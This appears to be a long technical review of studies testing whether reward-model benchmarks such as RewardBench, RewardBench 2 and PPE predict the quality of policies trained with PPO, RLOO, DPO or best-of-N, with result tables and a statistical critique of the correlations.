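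| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Accuracy here means correct yes-or-no classifications, not correctly ordered pairs. For all three qualities and all three policies, a reward model of moderate accuracy produced the best results. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting with the most accurate reward models. On relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best results also gave more variable scores than the most accurate one, which fits the theory about reward variance, but on factuality its scores were less variable.

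Chen and colleagues' models were old and small, which may limit how far their results apply, and they call for tests on larger ones. Their narrower finding, that the most accurate reward model is not necessarily the best one for training, has since appeared in the two sets of experiments below. These used newer policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion, so the small size of the earlier models does not explain the finding.

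The claim that moderate accuracy is best is weaker, for reasons that have little to do with size. The judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models, and were wrong about 22 to 30% of the time. Their errors should have favoured the most accurate reward models, though, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. But each comparison also set one most accurate copy against many moderate ones, so if their results were similar, a moderate one was likely to come first by luck. Using policies and reward models with 8 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found that more accuracy generally helped.

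### Reward variance in real training runs

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. Their gold model was ArmoRM, the top entry in the original RewardBench paper. They trained five reward models that differed in the source of their training pairs. Some pairs contained responses written by the starting policy, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with responses from many models. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order.

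| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that, like GRPO, compares several samples for the same prompt. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The squeezed gold reward was perfectly accurate but trained the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models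 did. For the first couple of passes, one of the proxies raised the gold reward even faster than training on the gold reward itself did. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall.

These correlations rest on six reward models, one of which was constructed to illustrate the argument. Among the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses give the same ranking, so only the artificial model distinguishes the two explanations. The results from those five would equally support measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses. Wen and colleagues found little benefit from doing this, but they trained all their reward models on the same pairs, whereas here some reward models were trained on the policy's responses and others were not.

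Razin and colleagues then used each of four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward varied with the policy, and this was still true when they replaced RLOO with GRPO. High reward variance alone was not enough to ensure a large gain in gold reward. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest of the four on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score. But because its accuracy was low, much of that increase did not carry over to gold reward.

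### Which errors do harm

In 2026, Shang, Razin and colleagues studied how different kinds of reward-model errors affect training. They found that the effect depends on the score a response wrongly receives, the policy's average reward, and how often the policy produces that response.

| Error | Effect on the gold reward |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may settle on it |
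| A bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best one | Harmful if the policy starts out writing it more often than the best one, because training can stall there |
| A wrong score is below the policy's average | Usually benign, because the response loses probability anyway, unless it is the best one |
| A response that the policy almost never writes has a wrong score | Benign over a limited training time |
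| A mediocre response gets a low score | Can be beneficial if the policy starts out writing it more often than the best one |

An example from the simulations shows how the beneficial case works. A policy has five possible responses. The best has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 50%, and three bad ones have −1 and 15% each. The average reward is 0, so each response's advantage equals its reward. Under plain policy gradient, each logit grows at a rate of probability times advantage, which is initially 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one. Because its logit grows eight times as fast, the mediocre response becomes dominant, and the policy stays near it for a long time.

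If a proxy instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.9, the best response grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre one shrinks. The policy moves directly toward the best response, even though the proxy is badly wrong about the response the policy produces most often.

Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy instead of the gold reward can save an arbitrarily long time when the best response starts out rare enough. If $p$ is the starting probability of the best response, training time grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ on the gold reward and at most as fast as $1/p$ on the proxy. A thousandfold drop in $p$ therefore raises the proven ratio between the two times by only about 70%. The proof also assumes that responses have nothing in common. If raising the probability of the mediocre response also raises that of the best one, the mediocre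 response may not be an obstacle.

A test with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave a similar result. The model was trained to satisfy two formatting rules in one answer, with a program checking the rules. When one rule was much easier than the other and each earned half the reward, the model could end up learning only the easy one. When only fully correct answers were rewarded, it learned both rules in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest.

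From this classification Shang and colleagues derive a more forgiving measure, harm-aware accuracy. For a chosen response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y_k^-$, an item counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)\;<\;\max\{\,r(x,y^+),\;\bar r(x)\,\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the starting policy's own responses to the prompt. A reward model may misorder the responses without losing credit, so long as every rejected response scores below that average. Calculating $\bar r(x)$ requires sampling from the policy, so this measure can't give one ranking of reward models for everybody.

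### Thirteen reward models on four policies

Shang and colleagues then ran the largest of these experiments with public reward models. They chose thirteen with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2 and trained four policies with each: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which were already instruction-tuned; OLMo-2-1B-SFT, which had only learned to imitate example answers; and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. They used RLOO on about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and three runs for each combination, and put the reward models' scores on a common scale within each batch. ArmoRM was again the gold model.

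Here are the average gains in gold reward for six of the thirteen, with their place among all thirteen in brackets:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 0.24 (12) | 0.36 (11) | 0.21 (12) | 2.18 (10) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 0.27 (10) | 0.35 (12) | 0.21 (13) | 2.11 (11) |
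| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | none listed | 0.37 (1) | 0.46 (1) | 0.22 (11) | 2.26 (1) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 0.29 (3) | 0.40 (4) | 0.27 (3) | 2.21 (4) |
| internlm2-1.8B | 39.0 | 0.22 (13) | −1.95 (13) | 0.28 (1) | −0.97 (13) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 0.33 (2) | 0.40 (3) | 0.28 (2) | 2.01 (12) |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score never ranked higher than tenth. The internlm2 reward model was the best for OLMo but made two of the other policies much worse. After training with it, Llama 1B won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting version, according to a GPT-4 judge. Razin and colleagues' theory allows for a reward model that works well for one policy to work badly for another.

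To compare benchmarks and training prompts on equal terms, Shang and colleagues relabelled the RewardBench 2 items with ArmoRM and recalculated each reward model's accuracy. The Spearman correlations with the gains, worked out from their published figures, are as follows:

| Starting policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | The same, without the two lowest scorers | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
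|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.24 | −0.41 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.40 | −0.69 | −0.12 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.89 | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.18 | −0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For three of the four policies, higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 went with a smaller gain, and for OLMo the ranking was nearly reversed. The relabelling does not explain this, because the official scores, available for eleven of the reward models, give correlations of −0.42, −0.36, −0.86 and 0.33. The correlation for Qwen is positive only because the two lowest scorers, internlm2 and RM-Gemma-2B, also did worst in training, and it becomes negative without them. Nine of the thirteen gains for Qwen lie between 2.18 and 2.21, so there was little difference among the other reward models for a benchmark to predict.

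Accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor for every policy, though still a weak one. Shang and colleagues see this as a reason to evaluate reward models on prompts like those used in training. However, the two sets of items also differ in the number of rejected responses (three per item in RewardBench 2, one in the UltraFeedback items) and in the models that generated the responses.

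The loss from choosing the wrong reward model also varied. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 would have given up 28% of the best available gain for Llama 3B, 24% for Llama 1B, 25% for OLMo and 6% for Qwen. Choosing by accuracy on the training prompts would have given up 26%, 18%, 16% and 3%, in the same order. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have found the best reward model for both Llama policies, but lost 22% of the gain for OLMo and 3% for Qwen.

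These results are far from the correlation of 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, probably because the two studies used different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues used copies of one model trained on labels with different amounts of random noise, so a less accurate copy was worse in nearly every way. Shang and colleagues studied the situation that a developer faces: their thirteen reward models come from different developers, with different data and base models, and differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as the number.

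### The gold model can change the sign

Shang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other judges, and their figures show how much the answer depends on this choice. In one repetition they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct again with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold model. Ten of the reward models have an official RewardBench 2 score and appear under every judge. For these ten, the Spearman correlation between benchmark score and outcome is:

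| Judge of the trained Llama 1B policies | Correlation with RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM | −0.29 |
| GPT-4, comparing answers with the starting policy's | −0.28 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 |

The five other reward models from the Skywork series took the first five places when the Skywork model was the gold model, but none placed higher than joint fifth when ArmoRM was. The correlation for accuracy on the training prompts also rose, from −0.12 with ArmoRM as gold to 0.76 with Skywork. Reward models from one series probably share much of their training data and so have similar preferences, which would raise both their measured accuracy and the scores of the policies they train.

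GPT-4 belongs to neither family and agrees with ArmoRM here. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation with relabelled RewardBench 2 accuracy is −0.39 for Llama 3B and −0.89 for OLMo, so the negative result doesn't depend on using ArmoRM as the judge. But GPT-4 judged only one run for each reward model, and results can vary considerably between runs. Under the Skywork gold model, the average gains of the top eight reward models span 0.09, and repeated runs with the same reward model typically varied by about that much. Deciding which judge is right would take human ratings of the trained policies' answers.

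## A test with human voters, one base model and DPO

Frick and colleagues collected human ratings of this kind to test Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a reward-model benchmark they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They call it the first reward-model benchmark explicitly linked to human preferences for the trained policies. They trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from two anonymous language models.

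### One training recipe with nine reward models

Every policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The training data came from three steps:

1. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena conversations, 500 from MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and 500 from MATH (a set of mathematics problems).
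2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness in the sampling.
3. Each reward model scored all 128,000 responses. Its highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a random rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models.

They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs, with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate throughout. DPO labelling uses only the order of the scores, so the shared β could not favour a reward model just for giving large scores, as it can in PPO.

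For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 involving each model. Frick and colleagues converted these votes into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on the two parts of PPE.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval | Accuracy on human preferences | Accuracy on correctness |
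|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 61% |
| None (unmodified base model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 61% |
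| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 61% |

On the Arena scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so the best policy, which led the base model by 38 points, would win about 55% of their direct comparisons. That is a small advantage per vote, but the unmodified Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large as the base model, led it by only 50 points. Choosing a good reward model closed about three quarters of that gap, as judged by Arena users.

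Four of the nine policies scored below the base model. Their intervals overlap with the base model's, so they may be no worse than it, but a developer who had picked any of their reward models would have seen no improvement from training. Only the top four policies have intervals entirely above the base model's.

The size of a reward model poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM reward model produced a policy that scored 31 points higher than the one from the 20-billion-parameter InternLM model, and the intervals do not overlap. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

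Users might have voted for long or neatly formatted answers rather than good ones. To check this, Frick and colleagues refitted the Arena scores with length and formatting as additional explanatory variables. The best policy's lead over the base model fell from 38 points to 32, so style explains some of the improvement but not most of it. The top six policies stayed in the same order.

### The two parts of the benchmark

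The first part of PPE contains 16,038 pairs of answers from earlier Chatbot Arena votes. The answers come from 20 popular models, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues compare each reward model's preferences with the voters' in seven ways, which fall into three groups:

- Accuracy leaves out ties and counts the answer that the voter preferred as the better one.
- Three measures of agreement compare its verdicts on whole models with those of the voters. Two of these are Spearman and Kendall correlations between its ranking of the 20 models and the voters' ranking. The third compares the win rates of each model against the others.
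- Three measures of confidence test whether the reward model separates the 20 models clearly and whether it is overconfident about their order.

Individual votes are hard to predict. Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate reward model, at 66.6%, and a combination of several large language models acting as judges reached only 68.6%. Some of this accuracy comes from a preference for longer answers. Frick and colleagues' baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, agreed with the voters on 59.8% of all pairs but on only 6.1% of those where the voter preferred the shorter answer. It was more accurate overall than three of the nine reward models, including the one used to train the fourth-best policy.

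The second part tests whether a reward model can recognise correct answers. It has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered a share of the prompts, 32 times per prompt, and a program checked every response. Frick and colleagues mostly discarded prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, since these give a reward model few chances to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

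All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, as they do in the data for DPO. But in the human preference part, the two answers in a pair come from different models, so a reward model can score well by recognising the stronger model's style. This does not help it choose among 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The correctness part has five metrics. Accuracy uses pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses across all prompts, after each prompt's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other three come from best-of-N selection, with the number of responses, K, ranging from 1 to 32. They are the highest share of correct selections at any K, the share at K = 32, and the average error compared with a perfect selector. If the share at K = 32 is well below the maximum, choosing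 from more responses has made the results worse, which is a sign of overoptimization.

### Accuracy predicted the votes best

Among the human preference metrics, accuracy was the best predictor of the Arena scores. Spearman and Kendall correlations with the voters' ranking of the 20 models barely predicted those scores. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' results.

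Accuracy over all the human preference pairs gives a slightly lower figure, about 0.71, when worked out from the published scores, so the 0.77 must come from a particular subset or a somewhat different calculation. The same arithmetic gives the following correlations with the policies' Arena scores:

| Metric | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on human preferences, all pairs | 0.71 |
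| The same, coding prompts only | 0.79 |
| The same, mathematics prompts only | 0.57 |
| Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking of 20 models | −0.05 |
| Accuracy on correctness, average of five tests | 0.60 |
| The same, MATH only | 0.75 |
| Area under the ROC curve, average of five tests | 0.63 |
| Best-of-K, highest share correct at any K | 0.59 |
| Best-of-K, share correct at K = 32 | 0.45 |

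A reward model can rank language models correctly and still often be wrong about individual answers, which may help explain the near-zero result for rankings. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, the highest of any reward model, but its accuracy on individual pairs was the lowest, at 56.6%. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 pairs, so errors on single answers can cancel out in the ranking. DPO, however, trains on the reward model's choices between individual responses to each prompt, and the policy trained on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's choices scored 1173.

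Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, by contrast, was among the worst at ranking the 20 models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69, but the policy trained with it scored 1200. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post from LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, suggests that accuracy suits training, which depends on ranking individual responses, while rank correlation suits evaluation, which ranks whole models.

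Correctness predicted the votes less well than human preference did. Frick and colleagues attribute this to people not always preferring the correct answer. A voter may prefer a clear answer with a small mistake, or may not notice the mistake. Correcting for style, though, slightly lowered the correlations for human preference and did not change those for correctness.

Frick and colleagues also tried judging each reward model by its weak categories instead of its average. They put the scores in six categories of prompts (such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics) on a common scale, then took a low quantile of the six scores for each reward model. With accuracy as the metric, this raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. They explain that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak, so one bad category can do more harm than several good ones can offset. This is plausible,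 but an increase of 0.03 with nine reward models is far too small to support it. The explanation also fits PPO better than the DPO used here, because the policy had no opportunity to search for weaknesses.

### The first RewardBench pointed the wrong way

The original RewardBench did worse, as its scores correlated negatively with Arena scores across these nine reward models. Shang and colleagues later found negative correlations for RewardBench 2 too, using a different training algorithm and different judges.

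Frick and colleagues deliberately chose popular, recent reward models that scored highly on RewardBench, because these would be the hardest to tell apart. This left out the weak reward models that a benchmark can identify most easily. The negative correlation they found therefore does not mean that RewardBench is misleading for reward models in general, since the correlation could still be positive over the full range.

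Errors in the benchmark's labels also matter more among high-scoring models. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) puts RewardBench's realistic ceiling at about 95% because some labels are wrong, and warns that a model scoring higher may have been lucky on a few items. It adds that further optimisation for RewardBench is likely to be counterproductive. Developers usually choose among the leading reward models, and in 2024 RewardBench would have helped them little with that choice.

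### How much nine results can show

The main weakness of the evidence for PPE is the number of reward models. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation $r$ from $n$ points is the Fisher transformation:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r$ = 0.77 and $n$ = 9, $z$ is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41. An approximate 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. The true correlation could be almost perfect or too weak to be useful. If the correlation stayed at 0.77, it would take about 39 reward models to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.6.

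This calculation assumes that Frick and colleagues chose one metric beforehand, but their main comparison shows 74 correlations (25 for correctness and 49 for human preference), all with the same nine Arena scores. With nine points, a metric unrelated to the outcome would reach a correlation above 0.77 about 0.8% of the time. Among 74 such metrics that were independent of each other, at least one would do so 43% of the time.

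The real metrics overlap a lot, so the number of independent attempts is much smaller than 74. With ten independent attempts, the figure would be 7%. Accuracy is also the obvious metric to try first, and RewardBench already used it, so its result is more credible than a correlation picked from the whole set would be. The finding about low quantiles is more likely to be due to chance, because it came from a further search over metrics and quantiles.

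The detailed results show signs of this noise. Frick and colleagues point out that mathematics was the most predictive of the five correctness tests. In the human preference part, however, mathematics prompts were the least predictive of the six categories. A developer should probably not draw conclusions from either result.

Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracy on human preferences and trained the two best policies. Without them, the correlation for accuracy over all pairs falls from 0.71 to 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85. The benchmark identified two good reward models but was of little use for ranking the other seven. The reward model with the third-highest accuracy trained a policy that scored below the base model, and the one with the second-lowest accuracy trained the fourth-best policy. Removing the best performers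 from any set tends to weaken a correlation, so the drop doesn't disprove the relationship.

Frick and three of his co-authors on PPE also worked on Athene. This overlap makes it more likely that the Athene reward models and the benchmark reflect similar ideas about what a good answer is, though it is not evidence of anything improper, and the votes were blind. The benchmark pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes also all come from Chatbot Arena. PPE therefore suits a developer who wants to please Arena users, but it may predict less well for a developer who uses other prompts or a different measure of quality, such as safety or factual accuracy.

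The Arena intervals overlap, so neighbouring policies cannot be ranked firmly. Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, for instance, could easily be in the reverse order. But noise in the votes can have only a modest effect on the correlation, because the nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points and the voting error for each is about 5.

These intervals do not cover differences between training runs, though. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, and a second run with the same reward model could have given a different Arena score. Repeated runs varied considerably in Shang and colleagues' experiments. DPO on a fixed dataset may be more stable than the RLOO they used, but without repeated runs we cannot tell how much of the 31-point gap between the two InternLM reward models came from the reward models.

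### Why off-policy DPO is a special case

Frick and colleagues tested only one base model and one algorithm, and they say that their results apply in that context and do not measure downstream performance in every case. They chose DPO over PPO, and warn that PPO may lead to more overoptimization or may need altogether different qualities in a reward model. They ask for experiments with other methods. Malik and colleagues later compared PPE scores with the results of PPO training.

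The DPO training was off-policy, meaning the policy learned from responses it had not generated itself during training. The reward models therefore only had to score the output of a familiar, already well-trained model.

If a reward model overrated answers with a confident tone, it would choose the most confident of the 16 responses in the DPO experiment. The policy would become somewhat more confident, and the process would end there. In PPO, the policy would go on to write new, more confident responses, the reward model would score those even higher, and the policy would move further in the same direction. A flaw that lowers the Arena score by a few points in DPO could therefore ruin a PPO run.

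The best-of-K metrics were meant to detect such flaws. Frick and colleagues suggest that they added little here because DPO is off-policy, and that developers who use algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization may find them more helpful. The two InternLM reward models show why this could matter. Averaged over the four language models that wrote the responses, their best-of-K results were:

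| Reward model | Highest share correct at any K | Share correct at K = 32 | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61% | 55% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 62% | 59% | 1173 |

The 7B reward model produced a much better policy after DPO than the 20B model did, but its selections deteriorated about twice as much when it had more responses to choose from. With responses from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, its share of correct selections fell from 57% at its best to 46% with K = 32 responses. On pairs of coding answers, it picked the correct program only 44% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, while the 20B model did so 58% of the time. The 20B model might well be the better choice in a pipeline that optimises harder against the reward model or trains on more code, but Frick and colleagues did not test such a pipeline.

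On responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, the closest of the four models to the policy in the experiment, the 7B reward model's share fell by 3 percentage points, about as much as the 20B model's. How badly a reward model overoptimizes therefore depends on which model's responses it scores, so a developer would want to run this test on responses from the policy they intend to train.

The choice of base model could also matter because Meta had already post-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The easy improvements were gone, so a mediocre reward model could add little or nothing. A policy trained only to imitate example answers would have more to gain, and perhaps all nine reward models would have improved it. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both found that the best reward model changed with the starting policy, but they used online reinforcement learning, so their results do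 not show how much the ranking would change under DPO.

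## Seventeen PPO runs with different reward models

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2 (ICLR 2026), with PPO, the algorithm that Frick and colleagues had left out. They trained the same starting policy seventeen times, each time with a different reward model, and ran best-of-N with a much larger set of reward models. The benchmark predicted the best-of-N results well, but in PPO the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

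### Six domains and one average

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions people had asked chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. Without this check, a benchmark could predict the results of a downstream test only because it contained the same questions.

| Domain | Items | What the reward model has to recognise | Top reward model's score |
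|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that correctly complies or refuses | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the actual question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | All of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

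The top reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

Ties is the only domain where the gaps between scores matter. One of its prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every correct colour above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If it gives red 2.0, green 1.6 and brown 0.5, it meets both criteria. If it gives them 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the order is still correct, but the policy would gain far more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

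The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following item counts about three times as much as one Focus item. This weighting can determine which training data look better. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on two preference datasets, one from Ai2's Tulu 3 project and one from the developers of the Skywork reward models. The best model trained on Skywork data averaged 66.7, and the best one trained on Tulu data averaged 63.5. The Skywork-trained model scored higher on Focus (93.7 against 71.3) but lower on Factuality (62.9 against 74.3).

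### Best-of-16 with one generator

For the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. This model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Ai2 had trained only to imitate example answers. Each of 113 reward models then scored the responses, and its result was the quality of the responses it scored highest for each prompt.

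The Pearson correlation between the RewardBench 2 average and the best-of-16 average was 0.87. The Fisher calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91, far narrower than the interval for PPE's nine policies. The 0.82 to 0.91 interval should probably be somewhat wider, because many of the 113 reward models share a base model or training data, so they are not independent. Factuality had the highest correlation of the six domains, and the Math domain predicted results in mathematics and coding well.

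The figure of 0.87 depends partly on the choice of generator. Malik and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the finished Tulu 3 8B, but found them too accurate for the purpose. Most of these models' 16 responses were already correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked, and results on the different tests no longer correlated with each other. If 15 of 16 responses are right, a random choice succeeds 94% of the time. The benchmark is therefore probably less predictive for a developer whose generator makes fewer mistakes than the one behind the 0.87 figure.

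### The seventeen runs

Malik and colleagues also used Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy for PPO, with prompts from the Tulu preference data and a KL coefficient of β = 0.05. They scored each policy by its average on nine tests from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite and reported the best checkpoint over several settings. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

Malik and colleagues trained all seventeen reward models themselves. Twelve were matched, meaning they started from a Tulu model and were trained on the Tulu preference data, which contain the same kind of prompts as the PPO runs. They made three of these twelve deliberately bad by flipping preferences in the training data. Of the other five, three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and two were trained only on Skywork data.

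| | Base model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu + Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu + Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu + Skywork | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
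| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
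| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The nine good matched reward models range from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all score between 59.5 and 60.7. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a similar levelling-off earlier. The highest-scoring of the nine policies was trained with a reward model that had one of the lowest benchmark scores, 55.5.

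The three reward models built on Llama Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the three best results in best-of-16. The policies trained with them in PPO gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points, no more than the policy trained with the matched reward model that scored 41.4 after training on flipped preferences. The policies trained with the two reward models that used only Skywork data gained 2.9 and 4.4 points.

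Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have produced a trained model that scored 54.5, missing 94% of the gain from the best reward model. Choosing by best-of-16 results would have led to the same reward model. Among the nine good matched reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score produced a trained model that scored 59.8, slightly below the average of 60.1 expected from a random pick.

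Even that average is close to the 60.3 that Tulu 3 8B DPO scores on these tests. Ai2 trained that model from the same starting policy on the Tulu preference data, using DPO and no reward model. All nine PPO results are within 0.8 points of its score. The starting policy and the preference data may therefore have limited the scores here, and the reward model may have affected only whether PPO reached that limit.

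### How the choice of runs changes the correlation

The seventeen runs support almost any conclusion about the benchmark, depending on which of them go into the calculation:

| Reward models included | Pearson correlation of RewardBench 2 with PPO |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 |
| The 12 matched ones | 0.88 |
| The 9 good matched ones | −0.26 |
| The 14 left after removing the three weakest | −0.72 |

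The correlation of 0.88 depends on the deliberately bad reward models. Reward model 12 picks the correct response in only 6% of cases, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and PPO with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Reward model 11 does about as well as guessing and left the policy's score where it was. A developer can use the benchmark to detect such failures, for example if a bug may have swapped the labels, but developers don't choose among reward models this bad. Spearman's correlation, which gives an extreme point no extra weight, is only 0.44 for the twelve reward models.

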